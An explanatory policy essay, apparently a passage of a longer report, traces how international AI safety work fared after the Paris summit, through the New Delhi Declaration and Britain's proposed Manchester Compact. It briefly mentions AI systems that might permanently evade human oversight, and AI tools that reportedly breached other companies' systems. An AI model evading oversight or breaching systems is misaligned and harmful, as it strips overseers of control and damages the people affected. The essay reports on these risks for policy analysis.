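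This was clearly not a complaint that the French had neglected catastrophic risk. But it doesn't show that safety language drove the Americans away either, because the Paris statement has so little of it. Vance raised several other issues that might explain the US refusal to sign. He warned against partnerships with authoritarian regimes, and China was about to sign. He attacked European rules on "so-called misinformation", and the only risk the signatories promised to address was to information integrity. He also wanted AI free of "ideological bias", and he complained that some of America's friends were driving reliable power off their grids.

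The most common explanation is that Washington objected to the words "inclusive" and "sustainable". The Times stated this as fact, while LBC mentioned only "reports" of American concern about the wording. Tennison inferred it from the administration's hostility to such terms. The eTrade for all commentary similarly guesses that the new government found the emphasis on the public good and the UN too "leftist". PYMNTS relayed a other explanation from a source close to the organisers, that people expected the US to abstain because it resisted strict regulation, although the declaration contained none.

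The explanation about wording is plausible. Under President Biden, the US had agreed at Seoul to a ministerial statement with "Inclusivity" in its title, so the word had been acceptable until the government changed. It had also become contentious in France, where a member of the far-right National Rally asked at the parliamentary hearing whether "inclusive" in the title of a round table meant that people should fear a militant AI. Bouverot replied that the organisers had chosen their titles long before the previous fortnight, and not for political reasons. But no named American official has confirmed that these words were the reason, so the explanation remains an inference.

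CSIS's claim that the two countries refused to sign "for very different reasons" is better supported, at least if Vance's speech reflects the American reasons. A paragraph on AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks might have answered part of the British complaint about security, but it would probably not have persuaded the US, whose vice president had just told the summit that he hadn't come to talk about safety.

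## Did the safety work begun at Bletchley stop?

Most of the work continued, though much of it is now done under names without the word "safety". Scientists published a second International AI Safety Report, more companies produced safety plans, and government institutes still work together on how to test models. The exception is the thresholds planned at Seoul, which neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 mentions. The New Delhi Declaration also contains even less about safety than the Paris statement, and the US and the UK, which had not signed in Paris, endorsed it.

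### Safety work at the Paris summit

According to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the Paris summit's official "Trust in AI" track focused on improving what governments had set up through Bletchley and Seoul: the international network of AI safety institutes, the International AI Safety Report and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The network held its second meeting at the summit. On the opening day, the department published *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), about a joint exercise in which the institutes tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

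Critics of the summit describe a much smaller role for safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes for RUSI that the report was discussed in a back room, and that organisations hastily arranged their own sessions on security threats and company safety plans in hotels around Paris. Transformer also says the report was in a back room, "while corporate executives took center stage". Even a friendlier account from AI for Good, a UN platform, calls the report "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's approach, which "looked to tools not rules". But *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, by the British trade association techUK, puts the report first among four key developments.

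These accounts are mostly compatible. The organisers had moved safety to the margins of the summit, but people were still working on it there. The critics were complaining about prominence, and officials can do useful work away from the main stage. Australia sat on the steering committee, so its officials had some reason to describe the track generously, and they list nothing that the track decided. But Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, whose RUSI commentary called the summit a setback for managing AI risks, still saw a year's progress in research at the side events.

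### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report changed less than anything else begun at Bletchley. About 100 experts wrote the first edition, supported by an advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. Wildeford (2025) notes in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the experts found evidence of emerging risks from both misuse and loss of control, the two kinds of risk in the Bletchley definition. AI might enable hacking or biological attacks, and it might permanently evade human oversight. The experts could not say whether progress would be slow or extremely rapid, and they considered the techniques for managing these risks immature. They made no policy recommendations, leaving any response to governments.

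The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. It has more than 100 authors and an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Governments therefore kept nominating experts to a project they had left out of the Paris statement.

The second edition expressed growing concern about misuse, including deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. It also found that AI systems had become better at working autonomously and that the risk of losing control of them remained, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, whose headline calls existing safety practices "insufficient". The report also covered jobs and early signs that people who depend on AI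 tools think less critically. The New Delhi declaration did not mention this edition either.

### The companies' safety plans

Many of the companies that joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments published their plans by the deadline, the Paris summit. Wildeford welcomed new ones from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and concluded that every top company investing billions in AI now had such a voluntary commitment. Mistral, the main exception, had promised a plan at Seoul but had not produced one by the time its own government hosted the summit. "It seems like no one cares", Wildeford wrote. The drafters of the Paris statement had removed a monitoring clause that would have given governments a reason to ask about missing plans.

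Having a plan is also an easy standard to meet. Wildeford thought most of the plans lacked detail on how dangerous a model must be before it needs safeguards, how the company would notice that a model had become that dangerous, and what the company would do next.

Legislators have since turned part of the promise into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November 2026 that New York's RAISE Act will require the same of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from 1 January 2027. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. In Europe, officials were already drafting a code of practice with detailed safety rules for general-purpose AI when the EU and its member states signed the Paris statement, which barely touched on safety. Campos and Touzet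 saw "promising advances" on frontier risks in the code's first drafts.

### What became of the Seoul thresholds?

The thresholds for severe risk have fared worst. Governments left them out of the Paris statement and, a year later, out of the New Delhi Declaration. It is unclear whether officials drew up proposals elsewhere.

Some of the technical groundwork is also unfinished. To set a threshold, governments need an account of how a particular ability could lead to real-world harm, which evaluators call a "risk model". In February 2026 the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still listed whether evaluations should use risk models as an open question for the network of institutes. Their doubt was reasonable, because many tests measure ordinary performance rather than danger, but it suggests that they were some way from agreeing on a threshold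 for severe risk.

The nearest thing to a government threshold comes from the United States. An executive order of June 2026 directs national security agencies to measure the hacking abilities of AI models and decide which are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers then give the government access for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu describes this arrangement and objects that the head of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

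The White House settled the details of its voluntary AI safety tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. It had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). One severe risk therefore now has a threshold, but it is secret and was set by one country, whereas the Seoul ministers had wanted proposals that governments could discuss together. It also concerns cyberattacks, which the ministers had not mentioned.

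### The institutes drop the word "safety"

According to Torchio, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Canada had their own AI safety institutes by February 2025, and the EU had given the same job to its AI Office. France set up its institute to evaluate AI and its safety in the same months that its diplomats were removing safety work from the Paris text. Wildeford was unimpressed by the French and Indian institutes, which mainly brought together existing organisations without new funding.

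After the summit, the British and American institutes and the international network all dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute shortly after the summit. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later in 2025 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The network was renamed in December 2025, as Hersey and Yoo reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (2025). It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it.

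The network still has all ten founding members, including the United States. In July 2026 it met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, on automated tests of language models. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers choosing suitable tests, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full abilities. The network will next turn to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. These methods are general, and companies could use them to measure a product's quality as easily as its dangers. Still, members have not dropped severe risks. Canada's institute advised evaluators to withhold sensitive details of tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

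The American role is harder to judge. CAISI hosted the network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026), the standards agency it belongs to, wrote that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. But the United States is not listed as a participant in the joint test published during the Paris summit. The AI Security Institute's list for a later exercise on agents includes the other nine members but not the United States. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's.

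In Britain, at least, work on loss of control continued after the institute was renamed, although the government did not mention that risk among its examples when it announced the change. In November 2026 the institute advised the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, a danger Bouverot had said there was no evidence for. The institute added that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

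### The New Delhi Declaration

Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), writes that the New Delhi Declaration "does not use 'risk' or 'safety' at all". This is correct for the official text, which the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted on 19 February. The words "safe", "frontier", "catastrophic" and "transparency" don't appear either. In the section on "Secure and Trusted AI", governments write that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. They do not explain what the security aspects are.

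The Paris statement looks substantial beside the New Delhi declaration, since its signatories at least named safety as a priority and commended the earlier summits. In New Delhi, governments mentioned no earlier summit by name and used the word "voluntary" ten times in a short text, mostly about new platforms and guidelines for sharing AI and spreading its use. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke at the opening about "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and about human safety, as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports, but neither subject appears in the declaration.

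The companies' new promises also moved away from severe risks. In the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, they promised to collect evidence on how people use AI and to test how well it works in different languages and cultures. This work is useful, especially for countries whose languages developers have neglected, but it doesn't replace the earlier promises.

Far more governments endorsed this text than had signed in Paris. The official list has 87 states, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, later gave a total of 91 countries and organisations. The list has 26 of the 28 Bletchley countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Of the six Bletchley countries missing from the Paris lists, only Türkiye is missing again.

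Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi text is hard to reconcile with its stated reasons for refusing to sign in Paris, since the text is vaguer on governance than the Paris statement and has only that one sentence on security. Campos and Touzet had read the refusal as a possible sign that Britain wanted to defend "the Bletchley legacy". That reading fits Britain's funding for its institute but not its record of signing declarations.

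The American endorsement is easier to understand. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the US had insisted that the Paris statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The French kept the references to the environment and the UN. In New Delhi, governments left out existential risk and the UN, and mentioned energy and natural resources only in terms of efficiency. They also dropped the words "inclusive" and "sustainable". The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that EU governments had received a draft with the same wording on security nine days earlier, so nobody removed stronger language at the last minute.

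### How much of this did Paris cause?

The Paris summit probably caused few of the changes to the safety institutes. Britain and the United States renamed theirs after refusing to sign the Paris statement, so they were very unlikely to be implementing it. A new US government with different priorities had also taken office three weeks before the summit. The institutes' international network changed its name later, after these two best-known members had renamed their institutes.

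Paris may have had more influence on the summit series. India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one, and Wildeford predicted in February 2025 that it would probably repeat France's approach. France had shown that a host could change a summit's focus from safety to investment and access and still attract most of the world's governments. But Bologa sees the New Delhi summit as the end of a gradual shift that began in Seoul. India also wanted American support, and it is hard to imagine this American government endorsing a text on catastrophic risk, regardless of what the Paris declaration said.

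The summit helped safety work by serving as the companies' deadline. Wildeford criticised what happened in Paris but credited the summits with a "strong role in galvanizing commitments". However, the Paris summit failed to check the results and set another deadline, and the New Delhi summit did not make up for this. The state laws now do some of that work.

### Geneva, the UN and Manchester

The Paris signatories backed two UN bodies on AI, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025: a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Speaking there for about 40 countries, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti listed arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats.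 These are closer to the concerns of the Paris statement than to those of Bletchley.

Switzerland will host the next summit, also in Geneva, on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the government has set two priorities: AI as a source of innovation and social progress, and its reliable and responsible development and use. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of carrying out these aims. The second priority could cover catastrophic risk, but it doesn't commit the summit to discussing it.

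Britain has meanwhile taken the subject to another forum. On 30 November 2026 Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign at its summit in November 2027. He fears that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister’s Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

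- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

This list includes both dangers named at Bletchley, loss of control and misuse, and the demand for independent checks goes beyond what governments asked of companies there. The choice of forum also resembles what Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended after Paris. He thought steering the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's goals would be a mistake, and wanted governments to deal with severe risks in a separate process with American support.

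That support is far from certain. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Britain's institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, where governments can discuss them.
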